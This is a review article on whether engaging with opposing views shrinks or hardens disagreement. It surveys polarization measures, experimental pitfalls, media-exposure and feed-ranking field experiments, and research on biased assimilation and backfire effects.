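# Does engaging with opposing views reduce or harden disagreement?

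## What does it mean for a disagreement to shrink or harden?

People who disagree deeply can read each other's arguments, try to imagine each other's point of view, or talk. Researchers have held two opposite expectations about whether this helps. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, trace the hopeful one to theories of intergroup contact, which hold that meeting members of an opposing group reduces prejudice if the conditions are favourable. The pessimistic expectation is that people argue inwardly against what they hear and become more committed to their own views. Researchers call this a backfire effect, meaning that a message moves people away from the position it argues for. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation on Twitter in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*.

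The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. AI-risk believers think there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, while AI-risk sceptics think the chance is very low. It is not clear what either group should expect from engaging with the other's views.

### Four things that can change

Issue polarization is the distance between two groups' beliefs or policy positions. If one group's average support for a tax is 6 on a seven-point scale and the other's is 2, the distance is 4 points. Experiments mostly study individuals, so researchers look at whether each person's answers moved. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* scored policy answers so that a higher number meant a more extreme position for liberals and conservatives alike, then checked whether people who saw the other side's news sites had moved up or down compared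 with people who did not. People also estimate how far apart the two sides are, and they are often wrong. Kim and colleagues call this estimate perceived issue polarization, and it can fall while the real distance stays the same.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other side. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. That gap shrinks to 40 if they warm to the other party by 10 points or cool toward their own by 10, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more goodwill. According to *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in the journal *Political Psychology*, seemingly harmless decisions, such as whether to ask about engaged ideologues or ordinary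 voters, can also produce substantially different results.

Accuracy about the other side's reasons is harder to measure, because people are poor judges of their own open-mindedness. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. To pass, a person has to state an opponent's case so well that the opponent's side accepts it. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism to write three arguments for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments without knowing which side the writers were on. An imitated argument passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as they agreed with their own side's arguments, or more. Roughly 54 percent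 of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism.

Understanding opponents and thinking well of them are only loosely connected. On veganism, among those who passed, 58 percent rejected the idea that their opponents are immoral, compared with 56 percent of those who failed. When passing required raters to agree outright, the figures were 70 and 44 percent, so the size of the link depends heavily on the scoring. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, with 1,648 participants, similarly reports that members of both American parties can imitate each other, although 83 percent of Democrats have an unfavourable view of Republicans and Republicans dislike Democrats in similar numbers.

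The last outcome is confidence in one's own view, which Brand and colleagues also asked about, on a seven-point scale. A person's confidence can rise while their position stays the same, a kind of hardening that nobody would notice from positions alone. Confidence in one's reading of an opponent is different, and it can also mislead. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether adopting another person's perspective gives insight into that person's mind. They concluded, as quoted in Nautilus, that it lowered accuracy, if anything, while raising people's confidence in their judgments.

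An invented case shows how the outcomes don't always change together. Ana wants her town to close its centre to cars, Ben opposes the plan, and they spend an evening discussing it. Each fills in the same questionnaire before and after.

| | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the closure (0 to 10) | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Warmth toward own side (0 to 100) | 75 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
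| Warmth toward the other side (0 to 100) | 30 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Opponent's reasons stated acceptably (out of 6) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence in own view (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Both have warmed to the other side by 10 points, which narrows each person's affective gap by 10 (Ana's falls from 45 to 35). Both can also explain the other's view better. Their positions are still 7 points apart, as they were before the meeting, and Ben is a little surer than he was. Whether the evening worked depends on what its organiser wanted from it. The 10-point warming in this example is also generous. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) of 77 treatments from 25 published studies, found that the average treatment shifted animosity between American partisans by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

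Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They asked 1,983 American adults to pick a political issue, write down their position and discuss it briefly with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When it posed as a member of the other party and agreed, affective polarization was 5.3 points lower than among people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Most of that difference came from greater warmth toward the other party. The perceived distance between the parties on the issue fell by 9.6 points. Participants' own positions did not detectably change.

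When the chatbot posed as a fellow party member and disagreed, affective polarization also fell, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder toward their own party. Few organisers of dialogue would want that result.

### What the participants do

"Engaging with the other side" covers activities that have little in common, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. It helps to sort them by what participants have to do.

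- Receive messages. Cross-cutting exposure is contact with news or messages from the other political side, such as a month of posts from its politicians. The reader does not have to answer, or even pay much attention.
- Imagine a point of view. In perspective-taking, a person imagines how a situation looks to someone else. All the material comes from their own head.
- Hear a story. In perspective-getting, the other person explains how the situation looks to them. Deep canvassing builds on this: canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgment, on the doorstep or by telephone.
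- Argue the other side's case. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people defend either their own position or the opposite one, some in a live debate and some in writing.
- Deliberate in a group. The best-known format is the deliberative poll, a survey of a random sample before and after balanced briefing, moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts.
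- Investigate jointly. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views design together the test or inquiry meant to settle their dispute.

Real programmes often mix several of these, so it is hard to tell which one caused the effect. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, point out that earlier field experiments on conversations had combined perspective-taking, perspective-giving (telling a story of one's own or someone else's) and perspective-getting, and they ran new experiments to separate the effects of the three.

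The activities also differ in how much effort they take. Almost anyone will glance at a post, but far fewer people will spend a weekend talking politics with strangers. Those who do were probably already more open to it, which causes most of the statistical problems.

### How to judge an experiment

Suppose the organisers of a weekend retreat survey 50 participants before and after, and average warmth toward the other side rises from 25 to 35. The retreat may have caused the increase, but Texas State University's *One-Group Designs*, a chapter from a textbook on research methods, lists common alternative explanations. An event in the news may have made everyone warmer toward the other side that week (the chapter calls this "history"). People also change over time anyway. Filling in the first questionnaire may have set participants thinking, or they may have filled in the second one carelessly.

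Regression to the mean is the least intuitive of these and perhaps the most dangerous for work on polarization. Anyone who scores unusually high or low once will tend to score less extremely the next time. The chapter's example is a bowler who averages 150, bowls a 220 and will almost certainly do worse in the next game. If the organisers invited people because their first ratings were very cold, some of those people were simply having a bad day, and the average would have risen even if nobody had spoken during the two-day retreat. People can change considerably without help. In studies of depression treatment, patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15 percent before anyone treated them.

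The remedy is a control group, which lives through the same news and answers the same questions but skips the retreat. People have to be assigned to the two groups at random. If they choose for themselves, the open-minded go to the retreat, and the comparison mostly reflects how open-minded people already were. With random assignment and enough people, the groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. A trial by Robert Blair randomly assigned undergraduates at four universities either to attend a workshop run by Braver Angels, an organisation that brings American conservatives and liberals together, or only to complete three rounds of surveys, according to the abstract reproduced by Brown University.

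The meaning of a result depends on what the control group did. Blair's study compared a workshop with no workshop. Kim and colleagues compared their chatbot conversations with one in which the participant talked to an agreeable member of their own party, so the 5.3-point difference does not show how people would have felt after no conversation.

Then there are the people who never turn up. The guide EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* works through an example in which researchers assign 100 people to a treatment and 100 to a control group, but only 80 of the first hundred take the treatment. Afterwards the treatment group averages 50 on some outcome and the control group 10. The difference of 40 is the intent-to-treat effect: the average effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they took it up. If assignment by itself does nothing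 for the 20 who stayed away, then the 80 compliers must account for the whole difference, and the effect on them is

40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

Comparing those 80 directly with everyone who went untreated would be a mistake, since the 20 who stayed away are unlikely to be a random selection. Someone deciding whether to send out invitations needs the 40, while someone who wants to know what the treatment does to people who go through with it needs the 50, which applies only to that sort of person. The two numbers can differ greatly. For Republicans in the Twitter experiment, Bail and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for everyone assigned to the treatment and 0.60 points for the 53 who complied fully.

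Some experimenters use a placebo to find the compliers in both groups. EGAP describes a voting study in which some households got an automated call urging them to vote and others got one urging them to recycle. The researchers could then compare the people who answered the phone in the two groups.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around the average. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a rise of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. On the scale that Bail and colleagues used, a standard deviation was about one point, so their two estimates come to 0.11 and 0.59 standard deviations.

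Every estimate also has a margin of error. The 5.3-point effect in the chatbot study has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 7.0, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. When researchers find "no effect", the interval includes zero. If the interval is wide, it may also include sizeable effects, in which case the study has settled very little.

Last, the results depend on when researchers measure attitudes. People are likely to feel warmest right after a pleasant conversation, and perhaps most eager to please. Kim and colleagues invited their participants back at least four weeks later for what looked like an unrelated survey. 82 percent returned, and the gains in warmth had disappeared. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, the average effect faded within two weeks. A study without a follow-up may therefore have measured only a temporary change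 in mood.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Even when two people's beliefs move closer together and stay there, they may be no closer to the truth. Suppose two engineers disagree about the chance that an old dam will fail within ten years. One says 70 percent and the other says 30, but the best estimate anyone could make from all the evidence is 10. They are off by 60 and 20 points, an average error of 40. If they talk it over and settle on 50, they no longer disagree, but each is now off by 40, so their average error hasn't changed.

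Now suppose they read a new inspection report instead, and each comes down by 20 points, to 50 and 10. They are still 40 points apart, so anyone who measured only the gap would conclude that the report had no effect. But their average error has halved. This is parallel updating, in which both sides shift in the same direction after seeing the same evidence and much of the gap between them remains.

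Some disagreement may be worth keeping. Brand and colleagues note that social pressure pushes people to conform, even in the reasons they give, and that dissent can improve a group's judgment, especially when its members deliberate and understand one another's reasons. A group whose members agree out of politeness could lose that benefit. Checking for this loss requires a question with a known answer or a forecast that can later be checked, and disputes over tariffs or veganism seldom involve either.

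## Does seeing more of the other side's media push people apart?

Cross-cutting exposure requires so little of participants that researchers can arrange it for thousands of people at once. Since 2018 they have reported several large field experiments, mostly in the United States. In some, they paid or encouraged people to follow the other side's accounts, read its websites or watch its television channel. In others, they changed what appeared in people's social media feeds. Most of the experiments found small changes or none. The clearest case of hardening is the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, so the argument that exposure hardens disagreement depends heavily on how reliable that result is.

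### A month of opposing tweets

In October 2017 Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Americans, 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans, who used Twitter at least three times a week. They used ten policy questions to place each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) for a month. They said the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would contain. Democrats got a bot that retweeted conservatives, and Republicans got one that retweeted liberals. The messages came from a list of 4,176 political accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups.

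People can follow an account without reading it, so the researchers paid participants up to $18 more for answering weekly quizzes about the bot's tweets. Participants also had to identify an animal whose picture the bot had posted twice a day and deleted just before the quiz. Of those invited, 65 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans followed their bot.

At the end of the month, invited Republicans were 0.12 points further to the right than uninvited Republicans, after adjustment for where each person had started. If the bot had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 1,000 (p = 0.008). The published test statistic implies a margin of error from roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. The shift is modest, equivalent to one person in eight moving a full point while everyone else stayed put. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which is indistinguishable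 from no movement.

At first sight the Republican results look like a dose effect. The estimate rises from 0.12 points for everyone invited to 0.19 for the 181 people who followed the bot all month, 0.31 for the 121 who answered some of the quiz questions correctly, and 0.60 for the 53 who got all of them right. But this pattern follows largely from dividing by the share of people who complied, as in the example of the 80 compliers. The researchers had invited 316 of the Republicans in the analysis, so the 181 followers are 57 percent and the 53 perfect scorers are 17 percent:

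0.12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.21

0.12 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.71

The published estimates come from a fuller statistical model and are somewhat lower. Still, a stricter definition of compliance means dividing by a smaller share, which makes the estimated effect larger whatever the tweets really did. The Democrats' estimate also grows, from 0.02 to 0.14, but its p-value stays at 0.45 or 0.46, which shows that the stricter definitions add no new evidence.

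The division also assumes that the tweets had no effect on anyone who did not fully comply. That is reasonable for people who never followed the bot, but hard to believe for the 121 Republicans who answered some of the questions and must have seen some of the tweets. If the tweets moved them too, then 0.60 is too high for the 53 who fully complied. The 0.12 estimate does not depend on this assumption, so it is the better number to remember.

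Bail and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what had caused the shift. The bots increased the amount of politics in people's feeds as well as the amount of disagreement, and the liberal bot may have shown Republicans more messages from women and ethnic minorities. The messages came from prominent people and organisations, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have been reacting against elites. The researchers also acknowledged that without payment, people might have ignored the tweets altogether. However, before collecting the data, they had registered the prediction that any backfire would be more likely among conservatives, which counts in the result's favour because they did not go looking for a party difference afterwards.

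### News sites and Facebook feeds

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) tested a gentler kind of exposure. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly divided them into three groups. Levy offered one group the chance to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times. Another group got the same offer for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, and the third got no offer. Participants weren't paid to subscribe, and about half of those with an offer chose at least one outlet. The outlets' posts could then appear in their feeds among other posts.

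About two months later, 17,635 people answered a final survey. The gap in warmth toward the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered the other side's news than among people offered their own side's. For those who actually subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.96 degrees. Political opinions did not detectably change, and the estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely.

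A degree is very little on a 100-point scale. In one long-running American survey, the same gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on the sample. Some or all of the difference Levy found might also have come from news from people's own side cooling their feelings toward opponents. Results from Levy's third group suggest that the opposing news caused most of the difference, but people in that group were more likely to finish the study, so this evidence is weaker. Facebook's algorithm may have kept the effect small, because it showed people substantially fewer posts from the outlets they had subscribed to when those outlets were from the other side.

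Perhaps mainstream news is too mild to provoke anyone. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak tried to create conditions in which a backfire effect should appear if it was at all common. Every other day for 12 days, they had liberals read a political article on Breitbart, The American Spectator or The Blaze, and conservatives read one on Mother Jones, Democracy Now or The Nation. Participants had to paste in the article's address and write their reaction. Browsing records showed they spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each article, compared with 40 seconds for an ordinary visit to a news page.

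Participants' positions on the economy, climate, guns, immigration and Donald Trump did not become more extreme. Those who read the most moderated slightly on guns. Some participants became colder toward people who disagreed with them on particular issues, but these differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Strong partisans did not react more negatively than other participants.

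The written reactions help explain why. For five of the six sites, more than half of the comments were neutral or positive, and fewer than 10 percent used uncivil language. One Democrat came away from an article with "a new grain of respect for Trump". But six articles is little exposure, and only 784 people completed the study. An experiment of that size might well miss an effect as small as the 0.11 standard deviations in the Twitter experiment. Casas and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues, in which people made Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage, followed the outlet on Facebook and signed up for its newsletters for a month. This did not polarize them either.

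*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Working with Facebook's owner, Meta, the researchers altered feeds for three months around the 2020 presidential election. In the treatment group, posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what people saw. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also made 272 estimates of effects in particular subgroups, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

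This result is limited evidence about the effect of opposing views, because much of what replaced the like-minded content was neither like-minded nor opposed. Posts from opposing sources rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent of the feed, or from about 55 to 71 a day, and most of them were not about politics. Only about 7 percent of the content the median Facebook user sees is political. At that rate, the treatment added roughly one opposing political post a day, whereas Twitter users in the earlier experiment could see 24. Nyhan and colleagues also note that they reduced like-minded content, rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

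### A month of CNN, seven months of Turkish news

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much heavier exposure to opposing media in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, published in 2025. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative American channel, and hardly any of its rivals. They invited these households by letter to take paid surveys. A randomly chosen group then got $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020, provided they passed quizzes on the programmes. The group answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

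*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes a study of 763 people, most of them strongly conservative, who had been watching 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. The treatment group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or more than 20 hours in all. If opposing messages normally drive committed partisans further away, that should have happened to these viewers.

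They learned from CNN instead. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that, compared with the control group, they were 13 percentage points less likely to agree that many more police would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to say that containing violent protesters mattered more than containing the coronavirus. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 degrees. However, their attitudes on race, climate change and policing hardly changed, and watching CNN had no detectable effect on how they voted.

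Broockman and Kalla attribute the learning to partisan coverage filtering, their term for what each channel leaves out. Fox had told its viewers little about the administration's mistakes in the pandemic, so CNN gave them facts they had not heard. CNN also leaves things out. CJR quotes Kalla telling a CNN presenter that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, a diplomatic success for Trump, about fifteen times as much as CNN had. Someone who switches channels therefore gets a different selection of facts, but not necessarily a fuller picture.

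The viewers didn't become fonder of the other side, either. They trusted Trump less but didn't trust Biden more, and they thought less of Fox but no better of CNN. When the payments stopped, most of them went back to Fox. Two months later, Lempinen reports, their opinions had returned almost completely to what they had been.

*Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment in Türkiye, with 4,720 participants in 2021 and 2022. The researchers assigned most government supporters in the treatment groups to an anti-government news outlet and most opponents to a pro-government one. For seven months, participants followed their assigned outlet on social media, received its main headlines weekly through an app and could win rewards in monthly quizzes. A control group had no assigned outlet.

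Both sides moved toward the outlet they had been reading. Government supporters became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, the AKP, and opponents became 5 points more likely to. The only effects still present a year after the experiment ended were those of the pro-government outlets on attitudes to the parties. Bowles and colleagues attribute these outlets' persuasiveness to their broader, more entertaining coverage, which included more stories that went against their own line.

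The effects changed over time, which matters for interpreting shorter studies. After four months, people reading pro-government news had become somewhat more hostile to the AKP, but by the seventh month this had reversed. Affective polarization between the two camps had fallen at four months, but that improvement was gone by seven. Had the study ended at four months, it would have shown a backfire in attitudes and an improvement in feelings, neither of which lasted.

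The Turkish results also suggest that moderation is not always good. Among people with weaker political loyalties, pro-government news reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations. The gap between the camps can narrow because more people have come to accept an authoritarian government.

### Changing the order of the feed

Researchers have since used browser extensions to alter social media feeds without the platform's help, intercepting posts before they reach the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

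An AI language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Those who saw fewer became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, while those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first case), and the researchers measured feelings only up to the day after the experiment.

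Piccardi and colleagues varied the tone of political talk, so this was not really a test of cross-cutting exposure. The additional hostile posts matched the participant's own politics, and people cooled toward their opponents after seeing more angry posts from their own side. This suggests that the results of an experiment on "opposing views" may depend heavily on how much hostility comes with the views.

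In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became more likely to think the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no such effect. Affective polarization did not change in either case.

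While the algorithm was on, it gave more prominence to conservative posts, and users began to follow conservative activists. The explanation seems to be that they kept following those accounts after switching back to the chronological feed. A null result from taking away like-minded content, as on Facebook in 2020, therefore does not show that years of seeing such content had no influence.

In the largest of the recent feed experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues invited other researchers to submit new ways of ranking posts, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied one of the five methods, or none, to each of 9,386 people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election.

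Taken together, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees because people warmed to the other party and cooled toward their own. Stray and colleagues put the gap's average growth in the United States at about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

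Two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects individually. One moved thoughtful or compassionate posts up and insulting or outraged ones down (0.042 standard deviations). The other added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics (0.044). Rankings that showed posts with broad appeal across the parties, or posts that contradicted party stereotypes, had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. People did not learn more about the news, even when their feeds contained more of it, and they did not report more empathy for the other party. They found their feeds slightly less pleasant.

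Stray and colleagues acknowledge that 1.5 degrees is well below the average of 5.4 in the meta-analysis of depolarization treatments, but they argue that most of those treatments are single sessions whose effects fade, whereas a platform can run a ranking indefinitely. Their extension also did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform could plausibly achieve more, though this is untested. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts had distorted the comparison.

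| Experiment | Source and dose | Duration | Beliefs and opinions | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from opposing elites, with payment | 1 month | Republicans 0.12 points to the right; Democrats no clear change | Not the outcome studied |
| Levy | Posts from up to four opposing news outlets, without payment | 2 months | No detectable change | Gap 0.58 degrees smaller |
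| Casas and colleagues | Six articles from extreme opposing sites | 12 days | No hardening | No reliable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded posts down from 54 to 36 percent of the feed; opposing posts up from 21 to 28 | 3 months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* | 5.8 hours of CNN a week, with payment | 4 weeks | Learning and some moderation, mostly gone after 2 months | Trump 3 degrees colder; no more trust in Biden |
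| Bowles and colleagues | One opposing outlet, through social media, an app and quizzes | 7 months | Both sides moved toward the outlet; only pro-government effects lasted a further year | Early improvement gone by the end |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 7 days | Not the outcome studied | 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.5 colder with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right when switched on; nothing when switched off | No effect |
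| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | 6 months | No gain in news knowledge | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Why did the Twitter experiment come out differently?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2018 experiment, with the same kind of accounts, payments and questions. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) builds the backfire effect into a mathematical model of opinion but still calls the effect empirically contested.

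Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) came closest to a follow-up in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*. They built Twitter bots that passed for ordinary men in London and attracted 1,336 followers from among users who had posted anti-immigration slogans. One bot posted a pro-immigration message every day for three months and also "liked" the posts of a random half of its followers. The researchers then counted how often people used the word "illegals", a hostile term for immigrants.

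Followers whose posts the bot had liked used the word more often than followers of a silent bot. Argument without likes did not consistently have this effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the likes may have made people notice the bot's arguments, because each like sends a notification. Another bot began by agreeing with its followers and moved toward the opposing view over the three months. It was most effective when it also liked their posts. These results give some support to the idea that opposing tweets can backfire, but the evidence is limited because one word is a crude measure of opinion and only about a fifth of the users the bots approached followed them back.

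Payments and quizzes don't seem to explain the backfire in the 2018 experiment by increasing attention, because the Fox viewers were also paid and quizzed, and they moved toward what they saw. The amount of exposure doesn't explain it either. A month at 24 tweets a day comes to about 720 short messages, which is hardly more exposure than 20 hours of CNN.

The source of the messages is a more likely explanation. In most of the experiments that found no hardening, people saw journalism, which has a slant but also contains information. The Twitter bots shared messages from politicians and other partisans 24 times a day, in a format with little room for facts. The source does seem to matter, though not in an obvious way. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* describes a survey experiment in which opposing views pushed people further apart when they came from experts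 but made no difference when they came from celebrities.

 The researchers behind that 2021 paper chose to show participants more of the people who held opposing views, and not just their posts.

Whether people chose what they saw may also matter. Levy's participants chose their outlets, the readers of extreme sites chose their articles, and the Fox viewers chose when to watch. The Twitter users had agreed to follow a bot without knowing what it would post, and some may have resented its posts.

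The shift might also not have lasted. Bail and colleagues measured opinions only once, at the end of the month, and the Turkish experiment shows that an early reaction against a source can reverse. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the p-value is still only 0.016 after doubling it to account for testing two parties. But a single significant result with a wide margin of error often overstates the true effect, and the real shift could be closer to 0.03 points than to 0.12.

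These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in several ways. A better test would keep the month-long period, the payments and the 24 messages a day, and randomly vary only whether the speakers are politicians, journalists or ordinary supporters of the other party. Bail and colleagues suggested in 2018 that messages from people outside the elite might work better. The researchers would need to ask participants about both their feelings and their policy views, and ask again some months later.

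## Why would the same argument drive people further apart?

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their own side at face value and pick apart evidence against it. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. If it is strong enough, two people who disagree could read the same pages and both come away surer of their views.

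### The death penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the students first saw only the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about the study's methods and its critics, judged its quality and again rated how far their views had changed.

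Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) reproduces the results. Supporters of the death penalty found the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points more convincing than the anti-deterrence study, while opponents found the anti-deterrence study 2.2 points more convincing. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

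One problem is that the students judged their own change, and nobody compared their attitudes before and after. A supporter asked "how far have you moved?" may simply answer with how strongly they feel. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in people's reports of their own change, but Guess and Coppock know of no replication that measured attitudes directly and found them moving apart. Still, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

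The experiment also had no control group, and every student read both studies, so nobody could tell what effect either study had by itself. One hint in the original data is that both groups moved the same way when they had seen only the results. They moved toward the death penalty after the pro-deterrence study (by 1.3 points for supporters and 0.4 for opponents) and away from it after the other study (by 0.7 and 0.9, respectively).

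Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014. The 118 people who read the same mix of studies as the Stanford students gave similar answers. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour, and opponents 3.1 points against. The researchers had also randomly assigned other participants to different combinations, from two studies that reported deterrence to two that reported none. But comparing the groups showed that each study reporting deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and each study reporting none lowered conservatives' belief by 0.50. Liberals' support for the death penalty itself hardly changed, so even people who accept a new fact may not change their minds about the policy.

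Biased assimilation is real, but it doesn't have to lead to polarization. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, work harder to refute them and judge them weaker. But a person can do all of that and still move slightly toward the argument.

### The backfire effect fails to replicate

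In a 2010 study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles that contained a misleading claim, and some of the articles also contained a correction. According to Poynter (2016), conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. If this were typical, fact-checkers would often be strengthening the false beliefs they were trying to correct.

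Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried the same approach on many more claims. In their first results, which Poynter reported, 8,100 people read corrections on 36 topics. Only the Iraq correction backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not. The finished paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), covers 52 issues. Across five experiments with more than 10,100 people, no correction reliably backfired.

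Research on vaccines is more mixed. Guess and Coppock describe two studies, from 2014 and 2015, in which correcting a myth made people who were wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. However, Velez and Liu (2024) note in *Confronting Core Issues* that a direct replication of the 2015 study failed.

Part of the difficulty is defining backfire. Guess and Coppock, who call it backlash, imagine three attitudes that the same person might express: one after seeing supporting information, one after opposing information and one after none. Backfire means that supporting information leaves the person less supportive than no information would, or that opposing information leaves them more supportive. Researchers can't observe all three attitudes in one person, so they compare group averages. If a group's average moves against the information, the information must have backfired for at least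 some members, but it may also have backfired for a few when the average moves in the expected direction.

With that limitation, Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in three experiments. In one, people watched videos for or against a higher minimum wage and then gave their preferred hourly minimum. Videos in favour raised that amount by about $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. Videos against lowered it by $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Another experiment presented evidence on gun laws to 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were strong. The only sign of backfire was among people who considered gun control unimportant, although the theory predicts it among those who consider the issue important. The effect disappeared after correction for the number of tests. Guess and Coppock concluded that backfire is "the exception,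 not the rule".

### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people usually move toward the evidence whatever they believed before, a pattern called parallel updating. A typical article or advertisement moves opinion by around five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

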